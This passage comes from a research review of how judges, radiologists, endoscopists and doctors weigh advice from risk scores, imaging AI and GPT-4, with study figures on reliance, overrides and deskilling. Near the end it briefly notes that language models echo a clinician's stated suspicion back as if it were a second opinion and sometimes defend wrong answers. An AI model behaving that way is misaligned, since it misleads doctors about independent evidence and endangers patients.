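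Anecdotes support this. Judges in New York City have said in court that they were ordering a release only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. Albright also cites David Hausman's study of immigration detention, which found that release rates fell by half after officials removed recommendations to release. But the scores changed at the same time, so the cause is less clear than in Kentucky.

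Albright could rule out several other explanations for the Kentucky result. A general turn towards leniency would have affected high-risk defendants too, but they saw no such effect. The same law required the police to stop arresting people for some minor offences, which might have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out.

Other explanations are harder to rule out because this recommendation was also a statute. Some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature, or because overriding it required an explanation. Others may have taken it as guidance on how much risk the state was willing to accept. Any of these would increase lenient bail below the cut-off and leave it unchanged above. The evidence that recommendations change decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so by protecting judges from blame. Albright claims only that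 the results are consistent with that explanation.

If judges do want protection from blame, they should want it most when they face re-election, as many American judges do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Defendant misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more closely did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

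This fits the idea of cover, since a judge who frees someone against a recommendation to detain has no one to share the blame with. But a simpler explanation could also be that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note in a policy brief for the American Constitution Society. A judge who locks up more people before an election will agree with more recommendations to detain, even without giving them more weight. It would be better evidence of cover if judges followed recommendations to release more closely, because a judge who was only getting tougher would follow those less.

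### Back to old habits

Kentucky's reform had a small and temporary effect on pretrial release. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The release rate rose less than the use of lenient bail, partly because some of the defendants whom judges excused from paying money bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

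Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37%, overriding the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of cases.

Judges may have returned to their old ways for several reasons. The Intercept (2020) reports that they faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. It dates the decline somewhat later, with more than half of the initial gain gone by the start of 2016. Esthappan attributes the decline to fading support from court administrators. Releasing more people also had drawbacks that judges could see. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), the American Judges Association's summary of Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million Kentucky cases, reports that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased.

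The theory of cover, at least in its simplest form, does not easily explain the decline, because the law still recommended release and judges could still have pointed to it. Perhaps they found that it protected them less than they had expected, or perhaps they had responded at first partly because the rule was new and had their attention.

The Intercept describes a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate score and set money bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson interprets this to mean that judges took "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. A preference for a stricter cut-off would not explain this racial difference.

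In New Jersey, by contrast, the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints New Jersey's judges, and that two successive governors supported the reform, whereas voters elect Kentucky's judges. New Jersey made many other changes at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Sentencing in Virginia

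Virginia introduced risk scores at a later stage, sentencing. From 2002, courts across the state calculated a score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. The aim was to divert the least risky quarter of them to probation or another lighter punishment. A separate score for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for those at high risk.

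Judges responded to the scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. Non-violent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be sent to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below.

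Judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of them and the most lenient almost 70%. Across all the non-violent offenders who received a score, the share diverted fell from 34% to 33% and the share locked up rose from 81% to 82%. Judges punished people with low scores less and people with high scores more, so the total amount of punishment hardly changed. If the scores had improved judges' predictions, locking up a riskier group should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

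Part of the reason is how judges treated young offenders. Young people reoffend more, so age counts heavily in the score, but courts have traditionally been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Young offenders' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it actually rose by 4. Their relative sentence length would have risen by 53%, but it actually rose by 12%.

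A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high risk score a short sentence may believe the prediction and still think a long sentence unjust, and sentencing law allows for that. "Algorithm aversion" is the wrong description of such cases because the judge has a different goal, as did the retail managers who wanted to clear their stock.

Leniency towards young offenders can't explain all of the judges' decisions. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white offenders with high scores than towards Black offenders with the same scores, and racial gaps in sentencing grew. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but had no local alternative to jail. Judges may also have had good reason to use the scores less over time. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, so a judge who understood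 the tool's accuracy might have given it only modest weight. The study also didn't compare the scores with advice from a human.

The sex offender score could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but its introduction unintentionally led to fewer sex offenders being locked up and shorter sentences on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection for a lenient sentence. Judges told them in interviews that freeing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac call this explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Albright gives the same explanation for a different decision in a different court.

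### Judging an override when the outcome is missing

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) set out to measure whether individual judges were right to override, which the Kentucky and Virginia figures don't show. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation based on both. By law, the judges were to consider only the risk of those two kinds of misconduct, so the researchers could evaluate them by a single standard.

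One problem for the researchers was that a judge may override the algorithm simply because he or she prefers to release fewer or more people than the officials who chose the cut-off. To remove that difference, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct that would have occurred if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking and only prefers another cut-off will match the benchmark exactly.

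The harder problem is that some of those low-scoring defendants stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the city's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. All judges therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some released more of them than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the group is the lowest-scoring 80% of defendants. When judges release 70% of this group, 10% of those released commit misconduct. The figure is 12% for judges who release 80% of the group and 14% for those who release 90%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases the whole group gives a benchmark of 16%. If 18% of the people released by the judge being evaluated committed misconduct, that judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points.

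Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These figures depend on the extended line, because few judges release everyone in a group. The researchers tried several ways of drawing it and got similar results. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

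Stevenson and Doleac expected judges' reluctance to lock up the young to influence bail decisions too, whatever the law says. Judges might then look unskilled when they were being merciful. But Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they examined defendants separately by age, race and seriousness of the charge. It also held when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Error therefore explains the overrides here much better than it did in Virginia.

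The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. They had about as much experience but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They stood out in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the less accurate judges also put too much weight on things like an out-of-state address.

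The less accurate judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not detectably fall. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a failure to filter out noise. Albright notes that it could also reflect fear of blame, since a shocking crime draws attention to lenient judges.

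### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the PSA by giving it to the court in only some cases. Each case was numbered as it arrived, and the number determined whether the assessment was available. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this procedure as essentially random. Court commissioners, who act as bail judges there, could release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail. The experiment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two more years of tracking what defendants did.

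*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the assessment moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they had the assessment and 58% when they did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of defendants in the group with the assessment committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. The researchers found no significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

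Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, the scores predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. Second, bail seemed to make little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail. For everyone else, requiring bail would not prevent misbehavior, so even a perfect prediction would not have helped the commissioner choose.

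In an interim analysis of 1,891 first arrests, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the commissioner had not seen it and about 75% when they had. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by only about 5.6 points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway, as with the admissions scores.

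The recommendations did not make the commissioners' decisions more accurate, and following them in every case would have done harm. In cases where the commissioners did not see the recommendations, they required cash bail 25% of the time. Following the tool would have raised that to about 37%, with more cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies tested different things, which helps explain why their results look opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, including its cut-off. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, so they tested only its ranking of defendants. A tool can rank defendants well and still have a cut-off that is too strict. The mid-Atlantic scores also predicted misconduct well, which the Dane County scores did not. Overriding the algorithm was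 usually a mistake in the mid-Atlantic study but on the whole a reasonable response in Dane County.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3. They told it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it the same facts about each defendant that the PSA used. It too was harsher than the commissioners and made more mistakes overall. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. It also had no access to police reports or arguments. The commissioners never saw its answers, so the test doesn't show how much weight a judge would give to such advice.

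*Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial of the PSA in four Utah counties that may help to separate judges' private knowledge from error. In most courts, a judge who overrides a score might have noticed something in the defendant's manner that no data set records. That possibility is largely ruled out in Utah, because judges there make the first bail decision from a file, without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained the documents the judges saw.

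### How judges describe their use of scores

Judges say they follow risk scores more often than court records suggest. In a national survey that Esthappan summarises, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. Kentucky's median judge departed from the recommendations about two-thirds of the time. This comparison calls for caution because the survey and the records cover different courts. The Dane County figures also suggest that a judge can truthfully report deciding in line with the recommendations most of the time while giving them almost no weight.

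Other judges reject the tools openly. Researchers found that judges in one Southern county saw the scores as a way to monitor them and take the skill out of their work, and effectively ignored the scores. In some places, court staff adjust the answers they enter until the score matches their own view of the case. The score is then partly a human judgment, and the judge who receives it may not know this.

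Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, and found that they used scores selectively to justify harsher decisions. The judges had heavy caseloads, had to protect the public while imposing the fewest possible restrictions, and were watched by voters and reporters. A high score helped them defend a strict decision under those pressures. In Kentucky, the recommendation also protected judges, but it did so by making it safer to be lenient. Experiments on reliance set out to measure how much advice influences a decision, but a judge who has already decided to detain someone can cite the score without having been influenced by it.

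## Radiologists and endoscopists reading images with AI

Researchers studying medical images can usually get a right answer for every case, from a biopsy or a panel of specialists, so they can count how often doctors reject good advice and how often the same doctors follow bad advice. Researchers studying bail had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if freed. Medical imaging researchers also have plenty of software to study. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology.

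### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

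| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were misled less than the others but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. All three groups also made the opposite error, choosing a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right.

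The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. At that 30% error rate, the inexperienced radiologists' figures work out at 62% correct overall. If the system were wrong only 5% of the time and they responded in the same way, they would get 77% right, though they might check a more reliable system less.

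Software that fails to flag a cancer can mislead doctors too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Unlike the earlier experiment, this study included unaided readings, so the drop in detection is better evidence of harm than the gap in that experiment. However, this study too was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors.

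Doctors may be misled as easily by people as by AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The errors made under the AI label fit the term "automation bias", but the cause may be a general readiness to accept advice when unsure.

### Why good predictions did not help with chest X-rays

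The most detailed study of how radiologists combine an AI's reading with their own found that they gave the AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from the records of 324 Stanford patients. For each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

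No definitive test exists for many chest conditions, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it used only the X-ray and the specialists also had the clinical history. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

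Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by about 18%. If all the radiologists had moved by the same share, their weight on advice would be about 0.18, less than half the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues' participants gave an algorithm when guessing how much a man weighed. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

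Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. Its predictions helped radiologists who were unsure but made those who were already confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Such a person starts with the odds of a finding, meaning the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. They then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives this prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum, and the researchers allowed each part of the sum to have its own weight:

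**log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without AI)**

If a radiologist combined the AI's reading with their own perfectly, b and d would both be 1 and the likelihood ratio would account for what the radiologist already knows. From radiologists who had read the same patient's X-ray with and without the AI, the researchers estimated that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave their own reading more than three times the weight they gave the AI's.

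The loss of accuracy came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same image. They also underweighted the prediction, but that alone would not have made them less accurate, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist reading an X-ray puts the chance at 10%, and the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's figure is twice the usual rate, so taken alone it suggests a raised risk. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence and applies the estimated weights will raise the estimate to about 16%. But the AI may have been responding to a faint shadow that the radiologist had already noticed and recognised as harmless. If only 8% of patients with this pair of readings have the finding,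 the radiologist should instead have lowered the estimate slightly.

The data fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would shift the estimate in the opposite direction from the correct calculation, and in those cases seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate. A model with underweighting alone could not reproduce that result.

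The chest X-ray experiment casts doubt on one proposed remedy for automation bias, showing users the probability behind each AI output, which Dratsch suggested according to the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists in the experiment saw these probabilities and 50 practice examples, but the uncertain probabilities still misled them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals would do better to leave some X-rays to the AI and others to a radiologist working alone, and seldom show a radiologist the AI's prediction.

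The radiologists showed algorithm aversion by the accuracy standard. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would have given more weight to a colleague's second opinion, so they may discount advice from any source. The AI model also dates from 2019, and radiologists might come to rely more on a newer one, especially if they learned how their cases turned out.

The results may differ from those of the mammography experiment partly because the answers took a different form. A radiologist giving a probability can move a little towards the AI's answer, while one choosing a BI-RADS category has to accept or reject the AI's suggestion. The mammogram readers had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

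### Good and bad advice were about equally persuasive

Two studies recorded each doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's, so we can compare how often good and bad advice changed their minds. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They showed 96 videos to 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. The AI highlighted areas that looked cancerous or precancerous, and the correct diagnoses came from laboratory analysis of tissue.

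The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of diagnoses, one made without the AI and one with it. The endoscopists were right 69% of the time without the AI and 74% with it, but the AI alone was right 85% of the time. In 16% of all cases, the endoscopist gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. In only 2% of all cases, the endoscopist abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

Those percentages make over-reliance look rarer than it was, because the AI was wrong in only 70 of the cases that endoscopists had initially got right. Endoscopists switched to the wrong answer in 20 of those 70 (29%). Correct advice was only slightly more persuasive, as they switched to the right answer in 86 of the 240 cases (36%) in which they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

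Endoscopists did have one clue to the AI's quality, a steady highlight, which accompanied 82% of the changes for the better but only 38% of those for the worse. When later asked why they had disregarded the AI, the endoscopists often could give no reason beyond a sense that it "did not feel right".

Following the AI every time would have produced 880 correct diagnoses instead of 770, a gain of about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest it would have led to about 16% more correct diagnoses, but their figure leaves out the 55 cases in which endoscopists were right to reject the AI's diagnosis.

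The second study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants first diagnosed all the images alone, choosing between two kinds of ear disease and a normal eardrum. They then saw the images again with probabilities from an invented AI that was right about 18 and wrong about 3. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

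Hedman and colleagues report two ratios for each group, which convert into the approximate shares in the middle columns of this table:

| Experience | Own errors corrected when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses abandoned when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on the three images the AI got wrong, before and after seeing its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 48% | 58% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 50% | 55% | 40% → 24% |
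| 6 to 10 years | 57% | 52% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 60% | 47% | 56% → 36% |

Across the whole group, participants changed their answers slightly more often after wrong advice than after right advice (54% against 51%). Some of these changes were inconsistency, since participants also changed 9% of their correct answers to wrong ones when the AI had given the same answer as them. The three images the AI got wrong were also harder than average, so participants had less reason to be sure of their first answer.

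More experienced doctors accepted more of the good advice and less of the bad. The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three images still fell by 20 percentage points, which contradicts Hedman and colleagues' claim that this group was not misled. They base the claim on a ratio below 1, which only means that those doctors stood firm slightly more often than they gave in.

Experience also helped the mammogram readers, but it was no clear advantage in the Barrett's study. The four experts corrected 28% of their errors when the AI was right, compared with 38% for the other endoscopists. Wrong AI advice misled both groups about equally often, though that comparison rests on only 18 expert decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which a realistic view of their own accuracy predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI, while neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably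 did.

### AI in everyday screening

In real screening programmes, where the software is usually right, AI can improve results even if doctors use it imperfectly. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the software did not flag them.

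Readers can't tell from these results how often the radiologists went against the AI, or whether they were right to. A radiologist who dismissed a correct warning would lower the detection rate, but nobody could see that from the rate alone. Sánchez proposes testing whether records of disagreement between doctors and AI could be used to measure safety.

Evidence from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, shows how hard it is to tell from results how much endoscopists rely on AI. The AI draws a box around anything that might be a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. With AI, inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at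 least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. Those who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies did not improve.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may have been averse to the software, and report that some disliked its alert sound. But a Danish trial of the same product, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found the reverse of the Norwegian result. It found a clear gain for experts and no significant gain for the others, using the same dividing line of 1,000 colonoscopies. Experienced doctors in Norway may have ignored useful prompts or already seen what the prompts pointed to.

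### Working without the AI again

Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the centres used AI or not depending on the date of the colonoscopy. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed all of them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

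The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a polyp that may turn into cancer). In examinations done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the endoscopists had started using AI to 22.4% afterwards. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that the endoscopists had come to rely too much on AI.

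The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

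Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had been doctors for nearly 28 years on average, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over a career. They were also still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues cite evidence that endoscopists' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on, and a habit of waiting for the AI's box could carry over to days without AI.

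In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and attend more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The Polish endoscopists found advanced adenomas at the same rate as before, which is consistent with this explanation, but such growths were too rare for the study to rule out a decline. Van de Sande and colleagues still see a danger if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off.

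In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a source of hypotheses and suggested that many trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. In these trials, the same endoscopists work with AI on some patients and without it on others, and using it may make them less attentive on the unaided examinations. A combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, which the Polish study cites, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it in more than 17,000 routine colonoscopies. Patients and procedures differed between the trials and the routine colonoscopies, so the smaller gap is only weak evidence that the trials exaggerate the benefit.

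The Norwegian study examined endoscopists' performance before they used AI and after it was removed completely. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference nearly disappeared after the researchers adjusted for which endoscopists had done the examinations. Any decline in Poland may therefore have been a temporary effect of switching between working with and without AI.

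The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, while the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size. If endoscopists had become worse at spotting only growths under 5 mm, the Norwegian result would not have shown it.

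## Doctors who consult language models

A language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that gives advice in conversation, can name a diagnosis, list the findings for and against it, and answer follow-up questions. A doctor might then find out whether the advice rests on something new or on a shadow the doctor has already dismissed. The chest X-ray readers could not find this out, because they could not ask their AI why it put the chance of an enlarged heart at, for example, 40%.

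*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* reported that GPT-4 could present its answers in the style of a clinician's reasoning without becoming less accurate, and argued that this gives doctors a way to judge whether an answer is likely to be right. Sánchez is less hopeful, arguing that checking a well-argued diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one alone, whereas a radiologist can check a flagged patch on a mammogram by looking at it again. This view is probably too pessimistic for some cases, because a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognise it once the model suggests it, or can order a test for it.

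At least one experiment suggests that doctors diagnose more accurately when a language model explains its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists diagnosed picture cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with advice from GPT-4, which was often wrong. They were most accurate when the advice included step-by-step reasoning, and less accurate when it was a bare diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses.

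### A better adviser that hardly helped

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of a language model as a diagnostic adviser, found almost no benefit. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The cases were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them.

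For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases, its median score was 92%.

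Some of that gap may have little to do with diagnosis. The scoring rewarded complete lists of findings, which a model can write in seconds and a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut short. Still, the model scored much higher than the doctors, and access to it barely improved their scores.

Goh and colleagues point to how the doctors used the tool, since the quality of a model's answer depended heavily on how the user phrased the question. The researchers had refined their instructions over several rounds, while the doctors received no training, and 16 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used such models less than once a month, if at all. Doctors who used them more often appeared to gain about 5 points from access and the rest nothing, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

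Another possibility is that the doctors distrusted the model. All 22 whose chat records survived consulted it, but they may have ignored its advice. A separate experiment makes general distrust less likely. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, decided what to do, read GPT-4's recommendations and then decided again. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Doctors were evidently willing to change their minds after reading the advice. Neither experiment included the same advice from a colleague, so neither can show algorithm aversion by the comparison standard.

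Sánchez also mentions anchoring, in which doctors settle on a first diagnosis and then dismiss correct suggestions that contradict it. Nobody measured this in the 2024 trial, but a later trial came close to testing it.

### Putting the model's answer in front of the doctor

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians that tried to fix the problem by redesigning the tool. The doctor and a customised version of GPT-4 assessed each case separately, and the model then described where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the model's assessment before giving their own scored 85% on average, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only the usual references scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%.

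If anchoring had been the main obstacle, doctors who committed themselves first should have gained much less than the others. They gained only slightly less, and the difference could be due to chance. The result fits poor use of the tool better, because the new design gave every doctor a full analysis of the whole case, however good or bad they were at asking for one. (Seeing the model's view first could also replace one anchor with another.)

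These trials did not track individual changes of mind, but their averages allow a rough equivalent of weight on advice:

**share of the gap closed = (score with the model − score without it) / (score of the model alone − score without it)**

The measure is 2/18 (0.11) for the 2024 trial. For the redesigned tool, it is 7/15 (0.47) when doctors went first and 10/15 (0.67) when the model went first. It reflects both how far doctors moved and how well they chose when to move, so it does not measure reliance alone. The cases and scoring also differed between trials, but it would be surprising if scoring differences alone produced so large a change.

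GPT-4 also helped more with decisions about treatment, where there was often no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone.

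Language models tend to shift their answers towards a clinician's reasoning when the prompt includes it, so a doctor who mentions a suspicion while describing a case may get it back as if it were a second opinion. This can make the doctor's and the model's errors less independent, but the calculation of how much weight to give advice assumed that they were independent. Challenging the model is not a dependable test of its answer, since chatbots sometimes defend wrong answers.

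### Wrong advice for doctors who had been trained

Training doctors is an obvious remedy if they use language models badly. Two trials in Pakistan tested doctors who had completed courses on AI.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors trained to use language models diagnosed written cases with or without one. Those with the model scored about 71%, compared with 43% for those without it, a far larger gain than in the American trial. The model alone scored about 11 points higher than the doctors who used it, so using it closed roughly 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model. The gain may have been larger because these doctors had learned to use the model well, or because they scored much lower without it than the doctors in the American trial.

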